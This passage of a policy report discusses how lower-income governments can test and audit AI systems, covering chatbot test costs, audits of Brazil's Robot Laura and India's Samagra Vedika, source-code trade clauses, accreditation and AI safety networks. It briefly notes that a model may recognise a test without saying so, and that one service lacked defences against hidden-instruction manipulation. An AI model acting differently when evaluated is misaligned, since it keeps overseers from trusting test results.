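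The team can make a model less likely to recognise a test by making the questions look like real messages. But the team can count only the cases in which a model mentions the test, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. With an open-weight model, specialists could look for signs of unspoken recognition in the model's internal activity, but few small teams would have the skills.

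Very rare failures are hard to find with a few hundred test questions. If the team asks 550 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. In a service that answers 100,000 messages a month, that would be around 500 dangerous answers. A test before launch also cannot show whether women follow the advice, but an audit can check that once the service is running.

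### Staff, computing power and time

People do much of the work in a test like this. Suppose the team needs 550 questions in Swahili and the same questions in English. If writing and checking each one takes ten minutes per language, the questions take about 180 hours. The chatbot then gives 1,100 answers, and if two people each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes another 110 hours. These times are guesses, and questions that need a doctor's opinion would take longer.

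A team of about five could probably do a first test in three months. It would need an engineer to run the chatbot and keep records, and at least two native Swahili speakers who also read English well. It would also need someone who understands statistics and a midwife or doctor, both of whom could work part time. Repeating the test after an update would take a few weeks, or days if the team has a reliable AI grader. Each additional language would need its own native speakers.

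The computing is cheap by comparison. Suppose the team asks every question three times, each English exchange uses 1,000 tokens, and the supplier charges a hypothetical US$20 per million tokens. The English test would cost US$33. At the highest ratios in *The African Language Tax*, the same test would cost about US$67 in Swahili and US$320 in Amharic. Dias reports that paid access can cost thousands of dollars, which is plausible for benchmarks with tens of thousands of questions. Testing agents also costs more, because they produce much more text per task.

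Local testing needs a suitable processor but not a data centre. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one high-end processor with 80 gigabytes. NileAGI chose models of 2 to 5 billion parameters because they can run on one workstation. The largest open-weight models need several high-end processors, which a team could rent for a few days.

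The research by Adan and colleagues also suggests that hardware is often not the main obstacle. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end processor time for an entire speech recognition study, including training the models. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to test an imaging model, and a team in Barcelona did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. The hospitals could probably have obtained such a card, but they did not have the specialists or the authority to run the study themselves.

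Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power, or of Kenya running a model in either joint test. They can't tell whether this was Kenya's choice. According to the same records, Canada, a high-income country, did not run a model in either test. For a test as small as the chatbot's, an institute with permanent staff could rent the computing power it lacks. An institute with processors but no permanent staff would have much more trouble finding people who know how to test and who speak the language.

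## Auditing AI systems already in use

A chatbot can pass a ministry's test and still harm people once it is in use. Testers choose the questions in the test, but after launch the results also depend on who sends it questions, what staff do with the answers, and which other records the system draws on.

Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, shows how much a model's performance score can leave out. It reads patients' vital signs and warns staff when a patient may be about to deteriorate. Eticas audited it, and the full report, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), cites two earlier studies. In one, researchers compared several models on about 121,000 hospital visits. The best had an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.697 for a standard warning score. AUC is the chance that a patient who deteriorated gets a higher score than one who did not, so guessing would give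 0.5.

In the other study, researchers looked at 60 patients with infections, before and after a hospital in Curitiba installed Laura. The time until doctors prescribed antibiotics hardly changed, and the average response time fell from 305 to 280 minutes. Laura may still be useful, since the study was small and concerned an earlier version that screened only for sepsis, but a high AUC doesn't show that patients get treated sooner.

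When an automated welfare system makes errors, the cause may be the records it uses. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link government databases and decide who qualifies for help. Amnesty International (2024) describes an Al Jazeera investigation which found that the system had attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people, who then lost their benefits. Officials reportedly refused to overturn the system's decisions even when people brought evidence that they were wrong.

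### The steps of an audit

An auditor starts with the contract, the user manual, any earlier tests, and a description of what the system is for and which version is running. Outsiders can often start with these documents too. The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* advises reporters to request much the same papers under freedom of information laws. Eticas audited a 2017 version of Laura, and the company was already changing the product, so the findings may not apply to later versions. The auditors agreed a written plan with the company before analysing any data.

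The next step is to find out who is in the training data and who is missing. Laura's general model was trained on data from patients in six hospitals in three Brazilian states. It uses vital signs, sex, age, room, ward and length of stay to predict death in hospital. The audit sample contained only seven patients under 18, so the auditors left them out. They suggested that Laura could display a warning when a patient belongs to a group too small to model reliably.

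The auditors then compared results by sex and age, using 2,867 adult records from one hospital. Laura predicted 818 deaths, and 421 patients died. It had flagged all but 23 of those who died, but just over half of its alerts were false alarms. The results for younger patients were as follows:

| Group | Deaths | Deaths Laura missed | Alerts | Alerts followed by death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
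| Men aged 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 19 |
| Women aged 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 11 |
| Men aged 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 102 | 58 |
| Women aged 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 114 | 48 |

The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39 and recommended warning hospital staff. Their evidence is weak. Laura missed 8.3 percent of deaths among these women and 5 percent among men of the same age, but each figure reflects only one missed death. Telling miss rates of 5 and 8 percent apart would take about 1,050 deaths per group, by the formula used for the chatbot.

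They also pointed out that a smaller share of the alerts for young women were correct. But a higher share of false alarms suggests the opposite problem, that Laura overestimated young women's risk more often. Readers can check this only because the bank published the counts as well as the conclusions.

Auditors also need to see how staff use the system. Laura raised an alert at any score above 0.069. The auditors called this cut-off arbitrary and attributed it mainly to how many alerts staff could handle. A patient who scores 0.068 is in almost the same danger as one who scores 0.070, but only the second triggers an alert. According to the company's informal surveys, doctors did not regularly use the screen, and some hospitals used it less than others. Much of this information came from the company because the pandemic limited fieldwork. With better access, an auditor could observe several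 shifts and record what staff did after each alert.

The effects on patients are the hardest part to measure, and the Laura audit did not measure whether the system saved lives. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records because the predicted death never happened. Some of Laura's 420 false alarms may therefore have been successes. An auditor could measure the effect better by introducing the system in some wards before others and comparing deaths.

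The last step is to publish the findings. The Inter-American Development Bank says Laura's makers took part voluntarily, and it published the whole report. An auditor should also return after a year or so to see which recommendations the company and the hospitals have followed.

### When few people are at risk

Suppose a welfare agency screens 1,000 people, of whom 2 percent, or 20, are at serious risk. Its system flags 80 percent of the people at risk (its sensitivity), or 16. It correctly leaves alone 90 percent of the other 980 (its specificity) and wrongly flags the remaining 98. Of the 114 people flagged, only 16 are at serious risk.

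The same system looks much better where the risk is more common:

| | 2% at risk | 20% at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at risk | 20 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 67% |

A supplier could test the system in the second setting, sell it for use in the first, and report the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. With 2 percent at risk, the system classifies 898 of the 1,000 people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly.

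The 98 false alarms may be acceptable if a social worker phones each person to offer help, but not if the agency stops their pensions. The agency could raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more than four of the 20 people at risk.

This problem came up in the child-welfare audit that the commissioning institutions never published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe its findings without naming the country. The audited system predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about three in every 1,000 children. It scores 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records, and suggests alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores.

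The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but at the cut-off in use, the model missed 27 percent of the children who were later separated. These figures also imply that most alerts are false alarms. Among 100,000 children, the system would flag 5,000, of whom about 220 would later be separated.

Not all the others are mistakes, because separation is only a stand-in for harm. The developers tried five possible targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. A child may be badly treated without entering the programme, perhaps because the programme has no places or the case never reached the agency. The model therefore identifies children who resemble past cases, and may miss the kinds of children the agency has always overlooked.

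The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information out of the training data, but the system still scored them. They had also removed indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores on average. Removing the variable didn't prevent this difference and made it harder to monitor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report how often children in each group were actually separated, so their summary can't show how much of the difference was error.

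The auditors recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. They don't know whether the ministry did so, and they assume the system is still running. Outsiders can't check their account of the system because the country is anonymous and the report is unpublished.

### Fewer than twenty in ten years

Robot Laura is the only full audit of its kind published in Latin America, as far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments, made up of second-party work, which an outside firm does with the system owner's cooperation, and third-party work by people with no such relationship. They include only work with documented findings on a particular system, and exclude journalism, advocacy and national readiness assessments.

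Researchers found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three audits they found in South Asia were all from India, and tested commercial face or speech recognition services rather than public systems. In Argentina, a university laboratory studied a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta. The laboratory worked from the published method and found contaminated training data.

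The total depends heavily on what counts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name only about six published audits, and their own 13 assessments with GIZ bring the total to about 19. GobLab, a university laboratory in Chile, has published summaries of its work on more than a dozen other public systems. Including those would bring the total well above 20, though Chile is a high-income country. A search could also miss audits in languages such as Indonesian or Vietnamese, and it certainly misses unpublished ones.

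Even 40 would be few compared with the 234 algorithms that a researcher has documented in Latin America's public sector alone. It is often unclear who runs these algorithms or whether they are still in use.

### The court case in Buenos Aires

The people who ran the systems cooperated with the Laura and child-welfare auditors. In Buenos Aires, campaigners had to go to court over the city's facial recognition system, which compared faces on surveillance cameras with a national list of fugitives. ODIA, a digital rights group, sued in 2020, and CELS, a human rights organisation, later joined the case.

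The parties' arguments appear in the appeal ruling, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023). CELS cited an official 2019 note reporting that the system had led police to 1,648 wanted people and to 141 "false positives", people detained without a warrant against them, who made up about 8 percent of the total. The city blamed mistakes in the list by courts and registry staff, and said there had been no false positives since September 2019. An auditor has to examine both the software and the list, because it makes little difference to someone wrongly detained which was at fault.

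The city also insisted that it searched only for people on the list, but the evidence showed searches for more than 15,000 others. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) quotes CELS blaming a lack of oversight for these searches. Even software that never misidentified a face could have been abused this way. An auditor could detect the abuse by comparing the search records with the official list, without knowing how the software recognises faces.

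The city had invited its ombudsman to audit the system through interviews, visits and documents, but it took a lawsuit to establish that illegal searches had taken place. When an audit depends on an invitation, the organization being audited may control what the auditor sees.

Even with legal power, there were contractual and political obstacles. The city argued that it could not make the developer reveal the source code, because it had bought a licence for a service and did not own the code. Costa's *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* discusses how such a contract and the supplier's trade secrets can also make it harder to obtain testimony. La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports that a court removed the judge who had ordered the system's suspension, two months before another judgment declared its use unconstitutional.

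Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) reports that the system was still suspended at the end of 2025, but that similar ones were spreading in Argentina's provinces. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) adds that Buenos Aires has kept installing cameras and buying new surveillance tools. The lawsuit stopped one system but did not establish routine checks on later ones.

### Amnesty's blocked audit

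Samagra Vedika links records in different databases that appear to belong to the same person. This is difficult because names and addresses may be spelled differently in each database. The software compares pairs of records, estimates how likely they are to match, and treats them as one person's if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the software can attribute a stranger's car to a poor family, and if it is too high, some duplicate claims are missed. A government that wants to save money has a reason to prefer a threshold that is too low over one that is too high.

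Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit the system. It expected the authorities to refuse access, so it planned to test EntityMatch, the general product on which the supplier, Posidex, had built Samagra Vedika. Journalists had already learned through information requests how the state's data were structured, so Amnesty could invent realistic records, submit them to EntityMatch, and see which ones it matched. By varying the records, Amnesty hoped to find out whether the software made arbitrary decisions, how accurately it detected duplicates, and whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

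The researchers could not afford the software, and buying it might also have required signing a confidentiality agreement. The state may have used different settings from those in the standard product, so even a successful test could have shown only what kinds of mistake were likely, not how many families had lost their food.

India's Right to Information Act protects trade secrets but allows their disclosure when the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. According to Amnesty, the authority replied that the company had rights over the code and data, without considering the public interest. A journalist who investigated the system writes for the Pulitzer Center that some requested files never arrived, even after an appeal authority ordered their release.

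Without an audit, the argument about Samagra Vedika is hard to settle. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* quotes an official saying that the system had become more accurate and that Al Jazeera had highlighted "a single case" of wrongful exclusion. Amnesty says the reporters collected testimony from dozens of people. In November 2023 the state's High Court found two women eligible for food, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, though they still had to wait for new ration cards. Neither side's examples show how often the system is wrong, which an auditor could estimate by visiting a random sample of rejected families.

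### Thirteen lighter assessments

Eticas's assessments with GIZ were quicker than audits, and most took place while developers were still building their systems. The assessors shared a questionnaire, reviewed documents, data and code with the developers and local experts, and wrote a report on the risks and possible remedies. They looked at bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security.

In Uganda, the assessors advised the developers of a system that estimates coffee harvests to include more balanced data on women and men and to remove farmers' identities before publishing any records. In Rwanda, they recommended adding population and building data to a landslide warning system so that its maps would show who was in danger. A farming advice service in Kenya and India had good checks on its answers, but no organised defence against users who try to manipulate it with hidden instructions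 and no plan for AI incidents.

The assessments produced clear outputs, but their outcomes are unclear, as with many workshops in standards aid. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the assessments helped teams notice risks and take action, but list recommendations rather than completed fixes. Whether a team followed the advice depended on its own commitment and money.

The timing of the assessments seems to have mattered. FAIR Forward, the GIZ programme behind them, reports in *Lessons Learned* that some teams had an assessment from the start, while others had one only after building their system. It describes the early assessments as "much more effective" because the teams could still change basic decisions. For example, a system designed for large farms may be impossible to adapt to small ones later. The programme gives no figures, and the teams that agreed to an early assessment may have been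 more careful anyway, but the explanation is plausible.

FAIR Forward recommends that contracts and grants require early checks, with enough local expertise to keep them from becoming a burden. These checks can identify missing data about women farmers, but an audit is still needed to find out whether officials later ignore the warnings or use the system for another purpose.

### The powers an auditor needs

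The cases suggest that a ministry should secure four powers before signing a contract, because the supplier will have little reason to grant them afterwards.

| Power | What the ministry should secure | Case that shows the need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and a test copy | Manuals, version history, earlier tests, and free access for auditors | Samagra Vedika, where researchers could not afford the software |
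| Data and records of use | Scores, alerts, staff decisions and later outcomes | Buenos Aires, where evidence revealed searches outside the list |
| Publication | A fixed date, and limits on what the parties can remove | The child-welfare report |
| Penalties | Deadlines for repairs, withheld payments and suspension | The GIZ assessments, where nothing followed if a team ignored the advice |

These rights also have to cover the supplier's own suppliers. A local firm can't promise access to records held by a foreign model developer unless its contract with that developer allows it. If the developer refuses, the ministry could require the local firm to keep its own record of every question, answer and model version.

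Auditors need a legal basis as well as a contract to access data, because they may have to see medical or welfare records. The Laura auditors worked with anonymous records, which protects patients but makes it impossible to link an alert to what happened after the patient went home. An agency could instead let auditors work with coded records in a secure office and take away only the totals. The agency may also have to collect sensitive information to detect discrimination. The child-welfare auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status only to check the system, not to score children.

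Someone other than the unit that bought the system should choose the auditor and decide what to leave out of the published report. The report can reasonably omit patients' details or an unrepaired security flaw, but not an error rate just because it is embarrassing. A ministry could give the supplier 30 days to correct factual mistakes in the draft, then publish the report with the supplier's reply.

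Penalties work only if the ministry can cope with the consequences of using them. A hospital with no other way to monitor patients can't credibly threaten to switch off the system, so it should keep a manual procedure and practise it. Withholding part of the fee until the supplier repairs a fault is a milder penalty that doesn't interrupt the service.

A contract with the supplier helps little when the government itself is misusing the system, as in Buenos Aires, or when no public body has bought it. In these cases, an independent regulator or audit office needs legal powers to demand records, enter premises, question staff, and order an organisation to stop using a system. Campaigners and journalists rarely have these powers. Amnesty wants governments to require suppliers to give independent auditors free versions of public systems, with access to the code, so that campaigners and journalists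 depend less on luck.

### Source code in trade agreements

A country that wants to demand source code, the instructions programmers write, should first check its trade agreements. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from requiring access to foreign-owned source code as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The rule also covers an "algorithm expressed in that source code". Software companies want such clauses because a government could pass their code to a local competitor.

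The article has an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to make its code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The corresponding clause in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Viet Nam and Peru, has no such exception for regulators. But that clause covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure, and allows companies to agree in commercial contracts to provide code. The agreement's general exceptions, such as those for protecting health, also apply.

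Critics fear that these clauses obstruct audits. The North American exception is for a *specific* investigation or examination, so it may not cover a law that requires every supplier of medical AI to submit its code before selling anything. The exception names regulators and courts, but not university researchers or groups such as Amnesty. It is also unclear how much of a modern AI system the clauses cover, because much of the system's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data rather than on instructions a programmer wrote.

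Defenders reply that a regulator with a reason to investigate can still get the code, and that auditors can learn a lot without it. The second point fits the cases here. The Laura auditors found the false alarms from predictions and hospital outcomes, and Amnesty planned to study EntityMatch through its answers. An auditor may still need the code to find out why a system fails or whether a supplier has hidden a rule in it.

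The United States once promoted these clauses, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code rule in e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization, saying that governments needed room to decide how to regulate technology. The text negotiators published in July 2024 contained no such rule, but clauses in existing agreements remained in force.

For a health ministry buying X-ray software, these clauses are probably a smaller obstacle than a badly written contract. The digital trade chapters of both agreements exclude government procurement, so a public buyer can still ask for code, or for a copy held by a neutral party in case of a dispute. The clauses matter more for AI that private companies use. A government negotiating a new agreement could ask for an exception that covers routine inspections as well as specific investigations, and that lets regulators share code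 in confidence with outside auditors, since few small regulators would have staff who could read it.

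## Accreditation, recognition and shared testing

A small regulator cannot test or audit every AI system its country imports, so it will have to rely on some results from elsewhere. Food authorities already do this through recognition, which means accepting another authority's test results or certificates in place of their own.

### How one country comes to accept another's food test

Suppose the laboratory that tests the green beans reports 0.10 milligrams of pesticide per kilogram. The importing authority wants some assurance that another competent laboratory would have found about the same amount. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, describes what a laboratory must do to provide that assurance. Its staff must be competent, its methods must work for the food in question, and its instruments must agree with shared reference measurements. It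 must also be impartial, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that would let someone else retrace a test.

Laboratories also compare their results with one another, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends parts of one sample to many laboratories and gives each a score:

z = (reported result − accepted value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the spread the organiser expects among competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction suggests a problem. If the accepted value is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.02, a laboratory that reports 0.13 scores 1.5 and one that reports 0.17 scores 3.5.

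An accreditation body checks all this by reading documents, interviewing staff and watching them work. The accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited to test beans for pesticides may not be accredited to test fish for salmonella.

The importing authority may know no more about the accreditation body than about the laboratory. Accreditation bodies therefore evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this arrangement for laboratories. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* (2025) counted 121 signatories in October 2025, which had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories. In January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), took over the arrangement and combined it with a similar one for certifiers.

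Laboratories are still scarce in many poor countries. In 2013, 37 of 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had no medical laboratory with international accreditation, and South Africa had 345 of the region's 380 accredited laboratories.

The arrangement also binds only accreditation bodies, so a government can still refuse a test result. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, by contrast, requires an importing country to accept an exporting country's SPS measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection.

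Governments have seldom granted equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 decisions since 1995. A common explanation is that the procedures are too demanding, particularly for developing countries. Delev and Greaves Siew put more blame on the treaty article on equivalence. The exporting country has to prove its case, and the two regulators may disagree about what the evidence shows. If the exporter asks for a wider agreement, the importer must discuss it but need not sign it. They think importers often refuse when they have little trust in the other country's regulators. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor country may struggle to produce the evidence and then fail to persuade the importer.

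### Catfish from Viet Nam and ten other countries

A 2015 US rule on catfish shows how a country can win or lose recognition. To keep exporting catfish and related species to the United States, countries had to document that their inspection systems were equivalent to the American one. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) would then send auditors.

*Eligibility of the Socialist Republic of Vietnam To Export Siluriformes Fish* (FSIS, 2019) describes how Viet Nam, a lower-middle-income country, gained recognition. FSIS reviewed Viet Nam's laws, regulations and inspection procedures in August 2017 and visited in May 2018. The auditors found some deficiencies but no immediate threat to public health, and the Vietnamese authority made changes in response. FSIS proposed recognition in September 2018 and received 41 comments. Recognition took effect in December 2019 and covers only raw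 fish from plants that Viet Nam certifies.

In their comments, a trade union and a consumer group objected that FSIS had audited few plants and that Viet Nam had asked it to remove 49 of the 62 eligible plants from the list before the visit. FSIS replied that those 49 had exported little, and that it was judging the national inspection system rather than individual plants. Its auditors visited eight of the remaining 13. That is a fairly large share, but outsiders can learn more from these visits about inspection at Viet Nam's main exporters than in the rest of the industry.

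Ten other countries lost access. FSIS (2018) told importers that it would refuse catfish certified on or after 1 March that year in countries including Bangladesh, Nigeria, Myanmar and The Gambia. Only countries that had met the documentation requirements and were arranging an audit could continue exporting. FSIS did not give reasons for individual countries in the letter. Weak inspection or a shortage of staff to prepare the documents may explain some of the exclusions, but Canada and Mexico were also excluded.

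The value of the trade probably mattered. Viet Nam supplied 91 percent of American catfish imports between 2014 and 2018, worth US$515 million in 2018. It had a strong reason to complete the paperwork, and American importers had a reason to want the application to succeed. A country that sold only a few containers a year might reasonably have decided that equivalence was not worth the effort.

American checks continued after recognition. FSIS reviews Viet Nam's records every year, audits the system at least every three years, and inspects shipments when they arrive. It tests imported catfish for more than 100 substances, including drugs, metals and pesticides.

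A lower-income state that imports AI is in the same position as the United States, and the supplier should have to prove that its product is safe enough. Article 4 doesn't cover chatbots or X-ray software, but a ministry could write a similar burden of proof into its contract. The ministry would still need people who can judge the evidence.

### Certifying a company or testing its software

ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, is the AI standard that most resembles existing certification schemes. A certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk controls and an improvement process for the AI it builds, buys or uses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this "a low bar" because it covers governance processes and documents, not how any system behaves.

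A chatbot company could earn a certificate for having a sound procedure for investigating complaints, even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The certificate could still be useful, because a company that keeps an inventory of its models and controls changes to them is more likely to know which version it has sold to a ministry.

Canada's accreditation body reached a similar conclusion after a pilot that assessed particular AI products as well as organisations' management. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the body concluded ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For riskier uses, it recommends adding rules for each sector on what to test and how to sample, as food safety schemes do. A health ministry that asks only for the general certificate would therefore miss these testing rules, which are the part closest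 to a laboratory test.

The certifiers need checking too. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Canada had already used a draft of the new standard to accredit its first such certifier.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that almost all the accreditation bodies, certifiers and certified organisations for ISO/IEC 42001 are in the Global North, and that uptake is minimal in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia. India, a lower-middle-income country, has started to build a system for accrediting certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form for certifiers applying to the country's accreditation board, and it includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers can therefore apply, but the form does not show whether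 any have been accredited.

Requiring certificates too early could also hurt local suppliers. The World Bank estimates that complying with standards and getting certified can cost a firm in a low- or middle-income country as much as US$425,000. That figure is for standards in general, and AI certification may cost much less. But even a lower cost would be harder to recover for a local start-up, which may have only one customer, than for a large foreign company that can spread it over many.

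Accrediting teams that test AI would be more useful to the health ministry than certifying management. ISO/IEC 17025 could provide a basis because it isn't limited to food or chemistry, but accreditors would need a way to check whether two teams get similar results. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that standards bodies use vocabularies that only partly overlap and that different laboratories' safety tests are rarely compatible. Models may also change every week, so a yearly certificate soon goes out of date.

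Proficiency testing could help with the first problem. An organiser could give several teams the same fixed version of a chatbot and a large pool of questions, from which each team draws 500 at random. If the chatbot's accepted failure rate is 8 percent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. A team that reports 12 percent would have a z-score of about 3.3, so it is probably grading answers differently from the others. The joint language exercise that included Kenya was not a test of this kind, because one institute ran the models for everyone.

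### Which foreign AI results a ministry can use

A foreign test is less useful the more its result depends on who uses the system, in what language, and with what records, rather than on the model itself.

| Foreign finding | Does it carry over? | What the ministry still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With its safeguards off, the model can help with a dangerous task | Largely | Whether it is buying the same version, with the same tools |
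| The model refuses dangerous requests in English | Partly | The same requests in local languages |
| The chatbot gives safe health advice in English | Often not | Its advice in local languages, and whether patients can follow it |
| The software finds disease on foreign X-rays | Often not | Results on local patients and machines |
| Hospital staff respond well to the system's alerts | Rarely | What local staff do with them |

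If British testers find that a model can break into a well-defended computer network, people in Malawi should assume that it could do the same there. The harm could still differ, because one country's power company may use older and weaker equipment than another's. In any country, a finding that a model *cannot* do something is less reliable than a finding that it can.

Test results on faces and voices transfer poorly. All three Indian audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted found that performance dropped sharply on Indian faces or voices compared with Western test sets. Language can cause subtler failures. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this translates word for word as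 "thrown away water", so a system that interprets it literally could miss an emergency.

A bad foreign test result is usually more informative than a good one. If the chatbot gives wrong doses in English, the ministry has good reason to expect the same mistake in Swahili and can ask the supplier to fix it before paying for a local test. If the English doses are correct, the ministry still knows little about the doses it gives in Swahili.

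The ministry also needs enough detail to decide whether a result applies to its own purchase. A foreign report should give the same details as one from the ministry's own team, such as the version and settings tested. For medical software, the report should also give the share of tested patients who had the disease.

### When reliance becomes dependence

A state that accepts foreign test results saves money immediately, but it may never train anyone who can tell whether those results are right. It then becomes a rule-taker, which must follow standards it had little part in writing and cannot check. If the foreign tester closes or changes its priorities, the state has no replacement.

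Foreign institutes' priorities already differ from Rwanda's. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes exist to study the most advanced models and their most extreme risks, and that none has a mandate to monitor systems already in use. This seems somewhat too sweeping, because Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems and the institutes have tested models in Swahili. But no foreign institute has as much reason as Rwanda to keep testing in Kinyarwanda.

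Secrecy makes foreign results harder to check. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil the test. The rule is sensible, but a state outside the group then has to trust the testers on the most important questions.

The United States still tests Vietnamese fish at the border. A small state can do something similar with AI at low cost. Suppose foreign testers report that a chatbot gives dangerous answers 1 percent of the time. A local team then asks it 200 new questions and gets eight dangerous answers. If the true rate were 1 percent, the team would get eight or more only about once in a thousand tries, so the report is wrong or doesn't apply locally. A check this small would often miss a true rate of 2 percent, but it would catch large errors.

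It makes sense for a low-income country to rely permanently on foreign results for some tests, such as those of whether a model can help make biological weapons. For language and health tests, the country could accept a foreign result for one version of a system and a fixed period if local staff repeat part of the test. By the second or third renewal, the staff might be able to run the whole test themselves.

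### Three networks

States can also pool their efforts through three international networks, which work in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member that is not high-income.

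The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has 15 member organisations, mostly from civil society and research. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), they include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and an AI laboratory owned by the technology company Cognizant.

The third is the UN-supported Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions by February 2026. Six are in Africa (Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal and Guinea) and five in Asia (India, China, Viet Nam, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan). The other three are Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia. Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal are least developed countries.

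| | Government institutes | Global South Network | UN-linked centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Improve the science of AI evaluation and make results comparable | Assess AI in real use and represent the Global South in policy debates | Share training and expertise |
| Work done | Joint tests of languages and agents, and a first guidance document | A launch in February 2026, with no completed joint test reported then | A cooperation framework, a workshop of six centres in Dakar, and lists of services that centres can offer |
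| Plans announced | More guidance, especially on agents | Five projects, including multilingual tests and guidelines for procurement | Blueprints for countries that want to set up a centre |

None of the three seems to have a public joint budget. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of an AI safety institute at US$10 million, but that money belongs to each institute, not the network. Because the figure is an average, Kenya's institute may have far less.

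Only the network of government institutes has a record of joint tests. Its new guidance explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep logs. This is the closest AI has to an agreed laboratory method. A ministry outside the network could use it too, but nobody accredits evaluators against it. The French institute's advice on working with few resources may be more immediately useful to a small team. It recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

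The Global South Network's plans are closer to what a health ministry needs. One project would examine whether AI helps doctors and other health workers, and another would turn test results into advice for public buyers. The network's members can publish embarrassing findings that a government might suppress, but they can't compel suppliers to give them access or fix problems, and they can't penalise suppliers for unsafe products. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

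The UN-linked network has the backing of the most lower-income governments, but so far it has worked on training rather than testing. The most impressive figures in Digital Watch's account come from a separate Saudi programme, in which 6,000 women from 86 countries completed a 26-hour online course in basic AI skills. Its organisers report a completion rate of 89 percent, but 29,000 women had registered, so that rate must exclude most of them. The programme reaches many people, but the record of standards aid gives little reason to expect a course alone to change what their institutions do.

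Kenya belongs to two of the networks, and the Indian university IIT Madras also takes part in two. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the university's centre for responsible AI, warned at the Global South Network's launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. If a country has five qualified people, attending the meetings of several networks could easily take up much of their time.

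### Ten states sharing one testing team

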